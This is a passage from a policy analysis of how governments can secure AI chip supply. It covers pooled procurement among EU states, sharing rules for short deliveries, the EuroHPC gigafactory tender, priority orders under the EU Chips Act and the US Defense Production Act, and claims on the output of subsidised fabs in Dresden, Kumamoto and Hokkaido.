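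Gluts have been common in the memory industry, which had more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s before repeated busts reduced it to three main ones. A government could therefore bargain by promising to buy a fixed amount every year for eight years, including the bad years, which could be worth more to SK Hynix or Micron than a high price in 2027. The government would risk paying too much in a slump, and it would need to use the memory in more than one generation of chips.

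A ministry should also watch American policy on raw HBM. CNAS proposes that Washington allow HBM exports only to approved chip designers, to stop diversion to China. This would probably have little effect on a government that works with an approved designer, but one that wanted to buy memory before choosing a designer might not be able to.

### How far money goes

A buyer can pay more to get chips that would otherwise go to someone else. Makers of AI chips spent years outbidding phone companies for TSMC's production slots, and some buyers still get extra memory at a higher price. A government could also afford the premium that TSMC reportedly charges for extra wafers. Doubling the wafer price would add only $110 million to an order whose parts cost $1.25 billion.

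Nvidia could easily match a government's offer for 4,400 wafers. It could turn them into 100,000 accelerators, which at $35,000 each would bring in $3.5 billion. In an open auction, Nvidia could therefore pay several times the normal wafer price and still make a large profit, while a government would have to justify every bid to its auditors.

TSMC does not allocate capacity on price alone. C.C. Wei said in July that the company would not suddenly charge customers four or five times as much, because they could not survive it. Although *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) cites supply-chain sources who see TSMC asserting its bargaining power more and more openly, the company holds capacity for Apple at lower prices.

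TSMC also does not need anyone's deposit to build plants, because it can finance them itself. It held $110 billion in cash and securities at the end of June, and *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reports nearly 25 projects under way. A deposit still shows commitment and covers the cost of a cancellation. But 박 reports that chipmaking equipment is in short supply, so more cash would not make the machines for TSMC's plants arrive sooner. According to *TSMC posts 6th straight quarter of record profit* (The Business Times, 2026), ASML's customers are already looking to order lithography machines for 2029 and 2030.

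Money alone is usually not enough to secure capacity on TSMC's newest processes. A ministry would have a better chance if it already had a tested chip layout, a memory contract, packaging arranged elsewhere, and a data centre that TSMC's staff can visit and confirm is connected to the grid. It should also request capacity for 2029 rather than next year. For chips it needs sooner, it would do better to place a firm order with Nvidia or AMD, which have already secured wafers.

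## Pooling orders among several states

Several governments ordering together can offer a supplier more volume than one ministry can, and a better chance of repeat business. EU members have bought vaccines and supercomputers this way, and since July 2026 eighteen of them have been trying to buy time on shared AI data centres. Besides a contract with the supplier, the members need to agree among themselves how to divide a delivery that falls short and what a member owes the others if it accepts a better offer elsewhere.

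### What a joint order adds

Suppose Germany, Poland and Portugal want their own chip, and Germany orders 50,000 accelerators, Poland 30,000 and Portugal 20,000. On the earlier assumptions, a design costs $500 million and the main parts cost $12,500 per accelerator. Alone, Germany would pay $22,500 for each accelerator and Portugal $37,500. If they pool their orders, all three pay $17,500 and save $1 billion in total, because they develop one chip instead of three.

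That saving disappears if they buy finished accelerators from Nvidia, which has already paid for its designs. They might get a discount, but 100,000 accelerators is still a small order for Nvidia. The main benefit is that the members stop bidding against each other. They can also offer repeat business. If they replace a fifth of their machines every year, the pool buys 20,000 accelerators annually instead of 100,000 once every five years.

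A pool is a better credit risk only if its members guarantee one another's purchases. In the earlier example, a government's 25% chance of cancelling gave the foundry an expected loss of $100 million on a $1 billion order. If three such governments split the order and each owes only for its own share, the expected loss is still $100 million. If the remaining members must buy the share of any member that cancels, the foundry loses money only when all three cancel. If they decide independently, the chance of that is 1 in 64, and the expected loss falls to about $6 million.

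A recession can lead several governments to withdraw at once, and few finance ministries would guarantee a neighbour's whole order. As a compromise, each member could agree to buy up to 25% more than it ordered if another member withdraws. If Portugal dropped out, Germany would take another 12,500 accelerators and Poland another 7,500, covering Portugal's 20,000. But if Germany dropped out, the other two would take only 12,500 between them, leaving 37,500 of Germany's 50,000 without a buyer.

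Pooling orders does not remove any licence requirement, because a joint order faces the same US tests as separate national ones. If Thailand joined the pool, its share would need a licence, and so would any spare accelerators that Germany later sent there. A joint order from one factory in Taiwan is also just as exposed to a blockade as a national order.

Pooling could leave states worse off if they install all their accelerators in one place. The withdrawn US draft of March 2026 would have placed the heaviest demands on the largest installations, so three centres with 70,000 accelerators each would have faced lighter conditions than one with 210,000. If Washington revives that approach, members would do better to spread their jointly ordered accelerators across several sites.

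### Who buys, who signs and who owes

Orders are easiest to pool among governments that want the same chip in the same year and have the same status under US rules. Each new member adds volume, but also another parliament that has to approve the money. A state outside the pool can sometimes buy through a member, as Norway and Iceland did when Sweden resold them Covid-19 vaccines from the EU's contracts. Reselling accelerators this way would be a re-export under US law.

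The members then need a purchasing body, and their choice largely settles who owes the supplier money:

| Purchasing body | Who signs | Who owes the supplier | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead nation | One government | That government, which collects from the others | It carries the others' debts and may put its own needs first |
| Central agency | The agency, in the members' names | Usually each member, for its own share | It can act only within the members' mandate |
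| Jointly owned company | The company | The company, from its capital or with members' guarantees | It takes time and money to set up |

Ordering through a lead nation is quickest for a single purchase. A company suits members who want to own a chip design or sign contracts that outlast several budgets, but a supplier will ask who pays if the company runs out of money.

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) is a central EU agency that buys supercomputers with member states. It has deployed 12 machines, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). JUPITER in Germany cost about €500 million. EuroHPC paid half, and the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia each paid a quarter. The EU also paid half of the €202 million for LUMI in Finland, and a group of ten countries paid the rest.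 Those countries divide their half of the computing time roughly in proportion to their contributions.

EuroHPC has pooled money more than purchasing volume, because it holds a separate tender for each machine. In March 2026, for example, it sought one supplier for a Dutch AI supercomputer that it will own (EuroHPC JU, *Acquisition, delivery, installation & hardware and software maintenance of "NLAIF" AI-optimised supercomputer*, 2026). Chip designers therefore see a series of medium-sized orders over several years instead of a single large order.

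Members must also decide what to buy. Reserved foundry capacity gives them the most control, but it is useless without a chip design. Finished accelerators are easier to use and divide, and members can keep some as a joint stock. Computing time in a shared centre is the easiest to divide, because nobody has to move hardware, but the centre's owner keeps the chips.

### Dividing a short delivery

Suppose only 60,000 of the 100,000 accelerators arrive. The members could cut every order by the same percentage, cover essential needs first, or favour those who paid more in advance:

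| Sharing rule | Germany (ordered 50,000) | Poland (ordered 30,000) | Portugal (ordered 20,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal percentage cuts | 30,000 | 18,000 | 12,000 |
| Essential needs first | 26,000 | 18,000 | 16,000 |
| Share of the deposit | 24,000 | 24,000 | 12,000 |

Under the Euratom Treaty of 1957, if the Euratom Supply Agency, which oversees fuel contracts for EU power companies, cannot meet every order for nuclear fuel, it has to cut all orders by the same percentage. This rule encourages buyers to exaggerate their orders. If Germany expected a shortage and ordered 80,000 accelerators instead of 50,000, it would get about 36,900, while Poland would get 13,800 and Portugal 9,200. A take-or-pay clause discourages this, because Germany would have to pay for all 80,000 if they all arrived.

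For the second rule, suppose the members have agreed that Germany needs 20,000 accelerators for essential services and the other two need 15,000 each. The first 50,000 cover those needs, and the remaining 10,000 fill a fifth of the rest of each order. Portugal gets more than it would under equal cuts, because most of its order is for essential work. But every ministry can describe its own project as essential, so the members should settle these figures before there is a shortage.

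Under the third rule, if Germany and Poland each contribute $400 million and Portugal contributes $200 million to a joint deposit of $1 billion, Poland gets 80% of its order and Germany only 48%. The rule encourages members to pay early, which helps the pool bargain with suppliers. But a rich member could pay more to get its chips ahead of the others, so the agreement should limit how much of the delivery depends on payment.

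EU governments had agreed to divide Covid-19 vaccines by population, but by April 2021 some had ordered too little of the BioNTech/Pfizer vaccine and were running short. When 10 million doses of it became available early, 19 countries gave up part of their share so that 2.85 million could go to Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Latvia and Slovakia. Sharing by need depended on each government agreeing at the time, and Austria, Czechia and Slovenia refused and took their full share.

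In a shortage, a chip pool would probably do best to guarantee each member a minimum and cut the rest of every order by the same percentage. Members who received less than their proportional share could then come first in the next delivery. This priority matters more for accelerators than for vaccines, because the missing chips may arrive several months later, and a member with an unfinished data centre can wait for them.

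### What AstraZeneca owed the EU

The European Commission negotiated Covid-19 vaccine contracts for all 27 member states, and each state bought its own doses. In August 2020 the Commission agreed with AstraZeneca on 300 million doses, with an option for 100 million more, and promised €336 million up front. AstraZeneca was due to deliver about 120 million doses by the end of March 2021 but delivered around 30 million.

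AstraZeneca argued that it had promised only its "best reasonable efforts". Its chief executive added that Britain, which the company was supplying from British plants, had agreed its deal three months earlier. The Commission sued in Brussels on behalf of the members. In June 2021 the court ordered AstraZeneca to deliver 50 million doses by late September, with a penalty of €10 for each missing dose. The Commission had sought far more, and both sides claimed victory. They settled in September, when AstraZeneca agreed to deliver the remaining 200 million doses by the end of March 2022.

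The pool helped Malta and Latvia, which could hardly have fought this case alone. But by the time of the settlement, about 70% of adults in the EU were already fully vaccinated. A lawsuit over delayed accelerators would probably end similarly, with members compensated a year after they needed the chips.

A chip pool needs a contract that fixes monthly quantities from a named plant and sets out how the supplier will divide its output among customers in a shortage. For example, the contract could bar the supplier from cutting the pool's deliveries by a larger percentage than the average cut for other buyers. An auditor would have to check the figures, since no supplier will show one customer another's orders. Nvidia has little reason to accept such terms while it can sell everything it makes, so the pool might have to pay a large early deposit to get them.

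### An offer to Germany alone

Suppose that, during the shortage, the US government arranges for Germany to get its full 50,000 accelerators if it buys outside the pool. That is 20,000 more than it would get through the pool. If these 50,000 are extra chips and the pool still receives its 60,000, Poland and Portugal can have everything they ordered, with 10,000 left over. But if the 50,000 come out of the same 60,000, the pool has 10,000 left. With equal percentage cuts, Poland gets 6,000 and Portugal 4,000.

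When the factories are full, the chips are likely to come out of the pool's share. Four contract terms would make it harder for Germany to accept them:

- The purchasing body holds the order, and the supplier may not use the pool's allocation to serve a member separately. Germany could still buy chips from elsewhere, which would not harm the others.

- Members count outside deliveries as part of the pool. Germany's 50,000 and the pool's 10,000 would then make 60,000 again, and Germany would owe Poland 12,000 accelerators and Portugal 8,000. Since American conditions might forbid Germany to pass the chips on, it should be able to pay in computing time.

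- A member that leaves loses its deposit. If having an accelerator now is worth $10,000 more to Germany than its price, the extra 20,000 are worth $200 million. At $35,000 per accelerator Germany's order costs $1.75 billion, so a deposit of about 11% would cancel out the gain.

- A member that leaves also loses its place in later deliveries and its share in any jointly owned design or data centre.

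The deposit works only if the offer is limited to chips. Anton Leicht, a policy researcher, doubts that Britain would refuse an American package of large data-centre investments and a broad exemption from export controls. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) also thinks Britain, Japan and South Korea would be unreliable members of a pool that Washington opposed, partly because they need American security guarantees. A $200 million deposit would not influence a government worried about its defence.

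Exclusivity clauses also need someone to enforce them. EU governments promised not to negotiate separately with vaccine makers on the Commission's list, yet Germany arranged 30 million BioNTech doses for itself in September 2020. German officials insisted this took nothing from other members, and the Commission never sued Germany over it.

The Euratom rules are much stricter. The treaty gives the Supply Agency the exclusive right to conclude contracts for nuclear fuel materials, and bans practices that give particular users a privileged position. France bypassed the Agency, arguing that the rules had lapsed, but the Court of Justice ruled against France in 1971. Power companies now usually negotiate their own contracts, and the Agency has ten working days to sign or refuse them.

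In the early 1990s, a German power company wanted to buy about 400 tonnes of uranium from the former Soviet republics. The Agency was trying to keep such supplies to around a fifth or a quarter of consumption, so it would sign the contract only if the uranium came from elsewhere. The EU courts upheld the decision. A chip pool could use a similar power to stop its members from all relying on one foundry. But member governments would have to give up the right to sign their own contracts, which governments rarely do for computers.

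The Euratom Treaty also has a sensible exception. If the Agency cannot deliver within a reasonable time, or can do so only at excessive prices, the Commission can let users buy directly from suppliers outside the EU for a year. A chip pool could similarly let any member leave if it has received less than half its order for six months. Germany would still have to stay if it had received 60% of its order. Governments would be more willing to join if they knew they could leave when the pool failed to deliver.

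### Emergency purchasing under the EU Chips Act

The EU Chips Act of 2023 lets the Commission buy chips for member states, but only in an emergency. The Council, where the governments vote, must first declare a semiconductor crisis on the Commission's proposal. If at least two states ask, the Commission can then act as their central purchasing body for products that critical sectors such as health, energy and defence need. The states and the Commission settle the terms in a separate agreement. The Act also allows priority orders, which a manufacturer must by law fill before others.

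The Council had declared no such crisis by the end of 2025, so nobody had used the power to purchase. The Commission relied on diplomacy even when a dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, left carmakers short of basic chips in October 2025. It was also consulting that autumn on a successor to the Act, so a ministry should check which version is in force before using the power.

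This power would probably do little for a government waiting for accelerators. The Council can declare a crisis only if a shortage is serious enough to damage critical sectors, and a long queue for AI chips may not qualify. Even if it did, the Commission would begin negotiating after other customers had reserved the output. An agency with emergency powers but no existing contract would still wait months for the plant to make a new batch of chips.

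### The gigafactory tender

On 30 July 2026 EuroHPC opened a tender for up to seven AI "gigafactories", large data centres that private consortia will build and run. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* lists 18 member states that have signed the joint procurement agreement, including Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland. The Netherlands, home of ASML, is not among them. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) give the minimum sizes in H100 equivalents:

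| | Medium centres (four planned) | Large centres (three planned) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum in the first phase | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per centre, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money per centre, expansion | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

Member states must at least match the EU's contribution. If all seven centres reach their minimum size, they will have the computing power of 600,000 H100s, or about 264,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s, measured by total processing performance (TPP).

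This pool buys computing time. Each winning consortium chooses its own chips and negotiates with Nvidia or AMD by itself, so up to seven European consortia could compete for the same accelerators. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm for access to hardware, after a trade deal between the EU and the United States, but such letters don't normally oblige a company to deliver anything. A joint option on, say, 100,000 accelerators, which EuroHPC could pass on to the winners, would have made better use of the members' combined buying power.

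EuroHPC signs the contracts on behalf of the states, but each state owes its own share. EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories*, a guide from before the tender opened, says that a government's commitment becomes binding if a winning centre is on its territory. States that commit money but host no centre may still buy computing time, while states that commit nothing have no part in the purchase. When a project has one full-size site and a smaller one abroad, EuroHPC divides the EU's money in proportion to the number of accelerators at each. For example, a Lot 2 project (the tender's name for a large centre) with 40,000 accelerators in one country and 10,000 in another would get four-fifths of the money for the first site and a fifth for the second.

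The EU will pay at most 17% of the cost of a centre's computing equipment, so a large centre has to spend about €1.2 billion on equipment to collect the full €200 million in the first phase. The regular payments start only when the centre opens, up to 18 months after signing, and continue for five years. This protects taxpayers if a project fails, but the consortium gets no public cash for the deposits that chip suppliers want years earlier. A bank may lend against the promised payments, but it would charge interest.

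Progress has been slow. The original deadline for bids was 12 November, but Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported in October that the Commission had moved it to 3 December after receiving none. Bidders for large contracts usually submit at the last moment, so the lack of early bids is limited evidence of failure. In November, EuroHPC extended the deadline for medium centres to 4 February 2027 so that governments could finish their budget procedures, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports that the deadline for large centres was later extended to 30 December.

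Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, called the delay "very regrettable" but said member states had asked for more time to arrange financing and contracts. She hopes the projects can start within a year. Early interest was high. ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026) quotes her as saying the Commission expected four or five participants and received 77 proposals.

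Money may be a bigger problem than the deadline. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out that only €1 billion of the EU's planned €5 billion is committed, and the rest depends on a post-2027 budget that governments have not yet agreed. Participants in the bidding also doubt that enough European companies want to rent computing power to train their own models, according to Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, which relays another outlet's interviews.

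American cloud companies could fill the gap in demand, since the tender allows them to be major customers. Open Future sees a contradiction here, because Europe wants the centres partly to reduce its dependence on those companies. The objection is fair, but a centre with an American customer is more useful to European researchers than one that never gets built, provided the contract protects the public buyers' computing hours.

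The tender also asks for infrastructure that foreign laws cannot interfere with, but the chips "remain American", as Stan (2026) writes in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, so the EAR still apply to them. Chinese-owned customers may use 757 H100s' worth of capacity without a licence, which is less than 2% of a large centre's first phase. An American exporter will therefore want to know who the customers are, but the tender restricts foreign access to the centre's data. Bidders need to resolve this conflict with their supplier before they sign, perhaps by having an independent auditor certify the customers' ownership.

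### Plans for a much larger pool

Some researchers want allied states to combine their resources to build AI systems as capable as the leading American ones. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, University of Oxford, 2025) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. It argues that if mid-sized economies pooled the data centres they already have, plan or could soon build, they could probably produce a frontier model within a few years, though keeping up would need much more investment.

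Pooling existing data centres appeals to chip buyers because it requires no new deliveries. The United States can block the next shipment far more easily than it can remove accelerators installed in Finland. But those machines already have users, and the blueprint's members would still depend on the same suppliers for replacements.

The blueprint cites Airbus and the European physics laboratory CERN as precedents. Both survived losing an important member. Britain withdrew from Airbus in 1969, but the British company Hawker Siddeley went on making the wings with German financial help, and Britain's state-owned aircraft maker joined as a partner in 1979. Spain left CERN in 1969 and returned in 1983. Neither project had to replace a departing member's share of a scarce product while another government was offering that product to the remaining members.

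Leicht's proposal is much larger. He estimates that a serious attempt to match the leading American developers would need about 3 million Blackwell-class accelerators over four years. The accelerators and the data centres to house them would cost $275 billion to $300 billion, out of roughly $500 billion for the whole project. He says he is no expert on chips and his figures could be well off, but he is fairly confident of their order of magnitude.

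Leicht's figures come to between $92,000 and $100,000 per installed accelerator. At $35,000 each, the three million accelerators would cost $105 billion, which leaves most of the money for servers, networks, buildings and power, and for a premium he adds for the project's inexperience. An order of 750,000 a year is nearly 3% of the high-end accelerators expected to ship in 2027, enough for suppliers to take the customer seriously. The seven gigafactories, at their minimum sizes, would have less than a tenth of the computing power he thinks necessary.

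A pool that large would face a greater licence risk because it would openly compete with American AI companies. Leicht thinks Washington could easily block the chips, and wants the members to respond by threatening to withhold chipmaking supplies. He presents the scheme partly as a plan and partly as a way to show how unlikely governments are to pay for it. A state that only wants machines for its universities and hospitals doesn't need a pool this large, and would attract less attention in Washington.

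He thinks the EU, Canada and Australia are the most likely founding members, and he expects the United States to try to buy some of them off. To prevent this, he proposes that members commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure at the start, in a form they cannot take back. Suppose a government pledges $50 billion and pays in $30 billion. If it leaves, it loses its stake, so an American offer has to be worth more than what the government still expects to gain by staying. That gain could be large while the project is going well. But if the first model is late or the chips stop arriving, the stake may be worth little, and a modest offer could break up the pool.

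## Paying for fabs and securing a claim on their output

Governments have funded chip factories, or fabs, far more readily than joint AI projects. Germany is paying about half the cost of a TSMC-led fab in Dresden, and Japan has committed roughly three times as much to Rapidus. But a fab sells its wafers to the customers that booked them, wherever they are. A chip made in Dresden may go to Malaysia for packaging and then into a car in Ohio. A government that helped pay for the fab has no claim on its chips unless the subsidy terms, a stake in the company, a purchase contract or a law gives it one.

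### Four kinds of claim

Most host governments rely on the terms of the subsidy to secure a claim on output. ESMC, the company building the Dresden fab, promised to accept priority orders in a crisis in return for its aid, according to the European Commission's *Commission approves €5 billion German State aid measure to support ESMC* (2024). Zeiss, which makes optics for lithography machines, and the materials company Zadient agreed to "fulfil orders on a priority basis in case of a supply shortage" (*Commission approves €288 million German State aid for first-of-a-kind facilities*). The Commission's *Commission approves €659 million German State aid for four new semiconductor facilities* lists the same promise for four more projects.

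A government enforces such a promise by withholding instalments or demanding money back, so it has the most power while the plant is being built. Later, the foundry can compare the repayment with what it would lose by complying. The full $20 billion fab in the earlier example earns $3.2 billion a year. If refusing the host's order meant repaying $500 million, its owner might well pay that to avoid letting down Apple. Vague wording makes refusal easier. "On a priority basis" doesn't specify how many wafers, how soon or at what price, so the grant agreement should give those figures.

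A government that buys a stake in a chipmaker gets votes and dividends, but it gets wafers only if the shareholders have agreed to share the output. Intel and Micron did this in IM Flash, a memory venture they founded in 2006, where each took chips roughly in proportion to its stake. The Japanese government holds a "golden share" in Rapidus that lets it veto major decisions, such as a sale to a foreign buyer, but the veto does not reserve any wafers for the government. To get wafers in a shortage, a government shareholder would have to sue under the shareholders' agreement or vote out the directors, and the company would still be bound by the contracts the old directors had signed.

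A purchase contract is the best protection against an ordinary queue, because it applies even without an emergency. Instead of giving a plant $1 billion, a government could use $750 million of it to prepay for 500 wafers a month over five years, at $25,000 each. That would cover nearly seven orders of 4,400 wafers, and a government without its own chip design could pass its slots to local designers. Courts enforce contracts slowly and mostly by awarding money, as the AstraZeneca case showed, so a government that already receives wafers every month is better placed than one that first tries to use its rights during a shortage.

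Finally, a government can order a plant on its territory to serve certain customers first, or block the plant's exports. In March 2021, Italy blocked a shipment of about 250,000 AstraZeneca vaccine doses to Australia. Doctors in Italy could use those doses, but a government that blocked a wafer of Nvidia processors would be unable to use it without memory, packaging and Nvidia's cooperation.

### The fabs that allies have paid for

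This table converts yen at 155 to the dollar:

| Fab | Process | Planned wafers a month | Owners | Public money | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumamoto 1, Japan | 28/22 and 16/12 nm | 55,000 | TSMC, with Sony, Denso and Toyota | Up to ¥476 billion ($3.1 billion) | Since December 2024 |
| Kumamoto 2, Japan | 3 nm | About 15,000 | The same four companies | Up to ¥732 billion ($4.7 billion) | About 2028 |
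| Dresden, Germany | 28/22 and 16/12 nm | 40,000 | TSMC (70%), Bosch, Infineon and NXP (10% each) | €5 billion | Late 2027, full capacity by 2029 |
| Rapidus, Hokkaido | 2 nm | Several thousand at first | The Japanese state and more than 30 companies | About ¥2.9 trillion ($19 billion) by March 2028 | Second half of 2027 |
| Samsung, South Korea | 2 nm and older | Not published by process | Listed company | Tax credit of 20% on investment | Already running |

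Only Samsung's Korean plants are making leading-edge chips in late 2026. Their 2-nanometre product is a phone processor, which is far smaller than an accelerator, so defects ruin a smaller share of the chips. Samsung's experience with accelerators, such as the Rebel100, is mostly at 4 nanometres. A ministry could reasonably ask for a large 2-nanometre accelerator, but it should expect lower yields than Samsung gets on phone chips.

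The first Kumamoto fab and the Dresden fab serve cars, cameras and industrial machines. These plants are useful, since the chips carmakers could not get in the 2021 shortage were mostly older ones like theirs. *Wired for Resilience* (Harithas, 2025) puts that year's loss at eight million vehicles. But neither plant can make a competitively fast main processor for an accelerator, even under a government order.

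TSMC first planned the second Kumamoto fab for 6- and 7-nanometre chips. In February 2026 C.C. Wei told Japan's prime minister that the company now wanted to make 3-nanometre chips there. By 2028 TSMC's fabs in Taiwan will be well advanced in using newer processes, which the company tends to keep in Taiwan, but 3 nanometres would still be good enough for a strong inference chip. Japan may therefore end up with two leading-edge foundries, one of them run by TSMC, which has the best record of any foundry company.

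TSMC has also shown that it can build quickly in Japan. Hsu and Reynolds (2024), in *Building a Silicon Consensus between the United States and Its Allies*, note that the company finished its first Kumamoto fab before its first Arizona plant, which was delayed by rising costs and labour disputes. Intel never built its €30 billion fab in Magdeburg, although Germany promised €9.9 billion, according to Clubic's *Puces électroniques, commandes publiques, usines accélérées… La nouvelle stratégie industrielle de l'Europe* (2026).

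The host governments have secured different promises. Japan's subsidy rules require the Kumamoto plants to keep producing for at least ten years and to raise output during shortages. This keeps production in Japan, but the rules do not specify who gets the extra wafers. The Dresden fab is an "open foundry", so any customer can place an order, and ESMC has promised small companies and universities special access to its capacity. South Korea's tax credit would be worth $4 billion on a $20 billion fab but gives the government no claim on its output. However, a 2022 law on strategic industries lets Korean ministers temporarily adjust supply in an emergency.

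### Rapidus

Rapidus began in 2022 with ¥7.3 billion from eight Japanese companies, but the state has since taken on most of the risk. Private companies invested about ¥170 billion more in early 2026, equal to about 6% of the public money planned up to March 2028. The government's plan for the company totals more than ¥7 trillion by fiscal 2031, including a second process at 1.4 nanometres, and relies on state-guaranteed bank loans for much of the remaining funding.

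In July 2025, less than three years after its founding, Rapidus showed working 2-nanometre transistors from its pilot line. That was an achievement for a new company, but working transistors do not establish that the process has a good yield. Production yield cannot be measured until production starts, and test wafers usually make a process look better than it is because their chips are small and simple. A buyer should ask how many defects per square centimetre Rapidus finds on wafers with large dies, and how that number has changed over the past six months.

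Customers are the weaker point, since James found no committed volume buyer and Fujitsu plans to make its chip on the later 1.4-nanometre process. Japan's strongest claim on the plant probably comes from having few rival buyers. A ministry that signed a contract now could ask for a fixed share of the output for ten years, and Rapidus would have good reason to agree. The same terms will be much harder to get in 2029 if the process succeeds.

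### How an EU priority order works

The Commission's power to issue priority orders comes from the 2023 Chips Act, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1781 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which is still in force. The European Commission's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026) would replace it but keep priority orders in much the same form. Under the proposal an order would go through these steps:

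1. The Commission asks the Council to declare a crisis, as it must before emergency purchasing. The shortage must keep critical sectors from getting, repairing or maintaining essential products, with serious effects on how they function.

2. The Council decides by qualified majority. The crisis stage lasts up to 12 months, and the Council can prolong it.

3. The Commission hears the company, then issues a decision that sets a deadline and, where relevant, the product and quantity.

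4. The company makes the chips ahead of its other obligations, and the buyer pays a "fair and reasonable" price.

Making the wafers can then take another three months or more, so a hospital that runs out of chips in January probably wouldn't have new ones by summer.

Under the 2023 Act, the Commission can give orders only to plants that have applied for a special EU status and to companies that accepted a duty to obey such orders along with a subsidy. ESMC has promised to apply for the status and has accepted the duty. The proposal renames the status and reserves it for "domestic undertakings", which may raise questions about ESMC because TSMC controls it. Even if ESMC did not qualify, the Commission could still give it orders because of the duty attached to its subsidy.

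A separate provision covers companies under foreign orders. If Washington told an American-owned fab in Dresden to serve the Pentagon first, the company would have to inform the Commission. If the American order seriously affected critical sectors in Europe, the Commission could issue a priority order of its own. The proposal does not explain how the fab could obey both.

Companies that carry out a priority order are not liable for the contracts they must break to fill it. The proposal's article on priority orders gives no compensation to the customers who lose their place, so a carmaker could lose weeks of production and have nobody to sue. The Commission may not issue an order that a plant lacks the capacity or technology to fill, or one that would unreasonably burden it. The beneficiary must also have taken suitable precautions against a shortage, so a ministry that never held a reserve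 or looked for a second supplier might not qualify.

The fines for ignoring an order are small. Under the 2023 Act, the Commission can fine a company up to 1.5% of its average daily turnover for each working day it ignores an order. If ESMC sells 480,000 wafers a year at an assumed €3,500 each, its turnover is about €4.6 million a day and the maximum fine is about €69,000. Three months of refusal would cost it a little over €4 million. A large customer might be willing to cover that, although ESMC would also risk losing its subsidy and goodwill in Germany.

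Priority orders could not currently produce an AI accelerator, because no plant the Commission can compel is able to make one. The Commission describes the EU as almost entirely dependent on the United States and Asia for chips below 5 nanometres. Priority orders protect the supply of chips for power grids, hospitals and cars far better than the supply for AI data centres.

### What the revised Chips Act would change

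In late November 2026 the revision was still a proposal, and the Parliament and the Council still had to agree on a text. The Commission had published it on 3 June, and the Parliament's industry committee had received it for examination (European Parliament Research, *Review of the European Chips Act (Chips Act 2.0)*, 2026).

The EU's 2023 Chips Act aimed to raise Europe's share of world chip production to 20% by 2030. Alliancy's *Le Chips Act 2.0 veut relancer une ambition européenne* reports that the share rose from 8.9% in 2021 to 10.5% in 2025, and that the EU's auditors expect 11.7% by 2030. European Parliament Research's *Chips act 2.0* (2026) calls the Act's results mixed and says it focused too much on building very large plants. The new proposal therefore tries to create demand as well.

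For a government that wants accelerators, the main addition is an advanced open foundry in Europe, which the Commission would treat as its highest priority. The foundry would make and package leading-edge chips, with pilot production possible between 2030 and 2033. Income Magazine's *UE estimează că are nevoie de 120 de miliarde de euro*, citing Bloomberg, puts the cost at €30 billion, which the Commission, member states and companies would pay. Like the gigafactories, the foundry depends partly on the EU budget after 2027, which has not been agreed.

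The foundry would have to "take into account" what potential buyers want, which is much weaker than giving them a claim on its wafers. The proposal's articles dealing with demand let the Commission bring buyers and manufacturers together and support joint procurement, but they oblige nobody to buy or sell anything. Before the proposal was published, Clubic had expected a stronger measure, in which governments would sign firm purchase contracts for European chips before the plants could deliver them.

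The common-purchasing article is more promising. In a crisis, the Commission could finance production on behalf of member states "in exchange for a priority right to the result". The bargain is sound but comes too late, because a government has far more to offer a foundry before construction, when the company still needs the money. A member state can ask for such a right in its own subsidy agreement without waiting for the new law.

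### Priority orders in the United States

The American version is older and much easier to use. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress renews for limited periods, the president can require companies in the United States to put national defence contracts first, without a legislature having to declare a crisis. The Pentagon attaches priority ratings to some 300,000 orders a year, most of them routine, so American suppliers know the procedure well. The Act's definition of "national defence" also covers emergency preparedness and critical infrastructure, and in 2020 the government used the Act to order ventilators from General Motors.

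These powers affect allies that buy from American plants. In April 2021 the head of the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker, appealed publicly to President Biden because he could not get enough American supplies. US officials denied that there was an export ban, but American manufacturers had to fill priority orders first. An allied government's order for accelerators being made in Arizona could fall behind priority orders in the same way, without any change to export licensing. Several allies have agreements that let them ask the Pentagon to prioritise their defence orders, but these agreements would probably not cover computers for universities.

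### What a protected wafer costs in Dresden

ESMC's plant has €5 billion in state aid and a planned output of 480,000 wafers a year. Digital Watch's *European Commission approves €5 billion state aid for new microchip plant* gives the total cost as €10 billion. Spread over ten years at full capacity, the aid comes to about €1,040 per wafer, but most of those wafers will go to ordinary customers who would have paid for them anyway.

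A fairer measure of security counts only "protected" wafers, which the authorities could redirect to critical users in a crisis. Suppose each crisis lasts a full year, the plant runs at capacity throughout, and Germany gets none of its money back through taxes or profit-sharing:

| Share of output redirected in a crisis | One crisis in ten years | Two crises in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | €104,000 per wafer | €52,000 |
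| 25% | €41,700 | €20,800 |
| 50% | €20,800 | €10,400 |

The buyer still has to pay perhaps €3,500 for each wafer. Even if the authorities redirect half the output in two crises, the subsidy for each protected wafer is about three times its price. If no crisis comes, the subsidy will have protected no wafers, although it may still have been worthwhile, as fire insurance is when there is no fire.

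Only part of the €5 billion in aid should count as the price of crisis protection, since Germany also gets jobs, tax revenue and a nearby supplier for its carmakers. If that part is a fifth, all the figures in the table fall by 80%. Germany could also have asked for a standing right to buy 10% of the output for ten years. That right would cover 480,000 wafers, at €10,400 of aid per wafer, and would not depend on the Council declaring a crisis.

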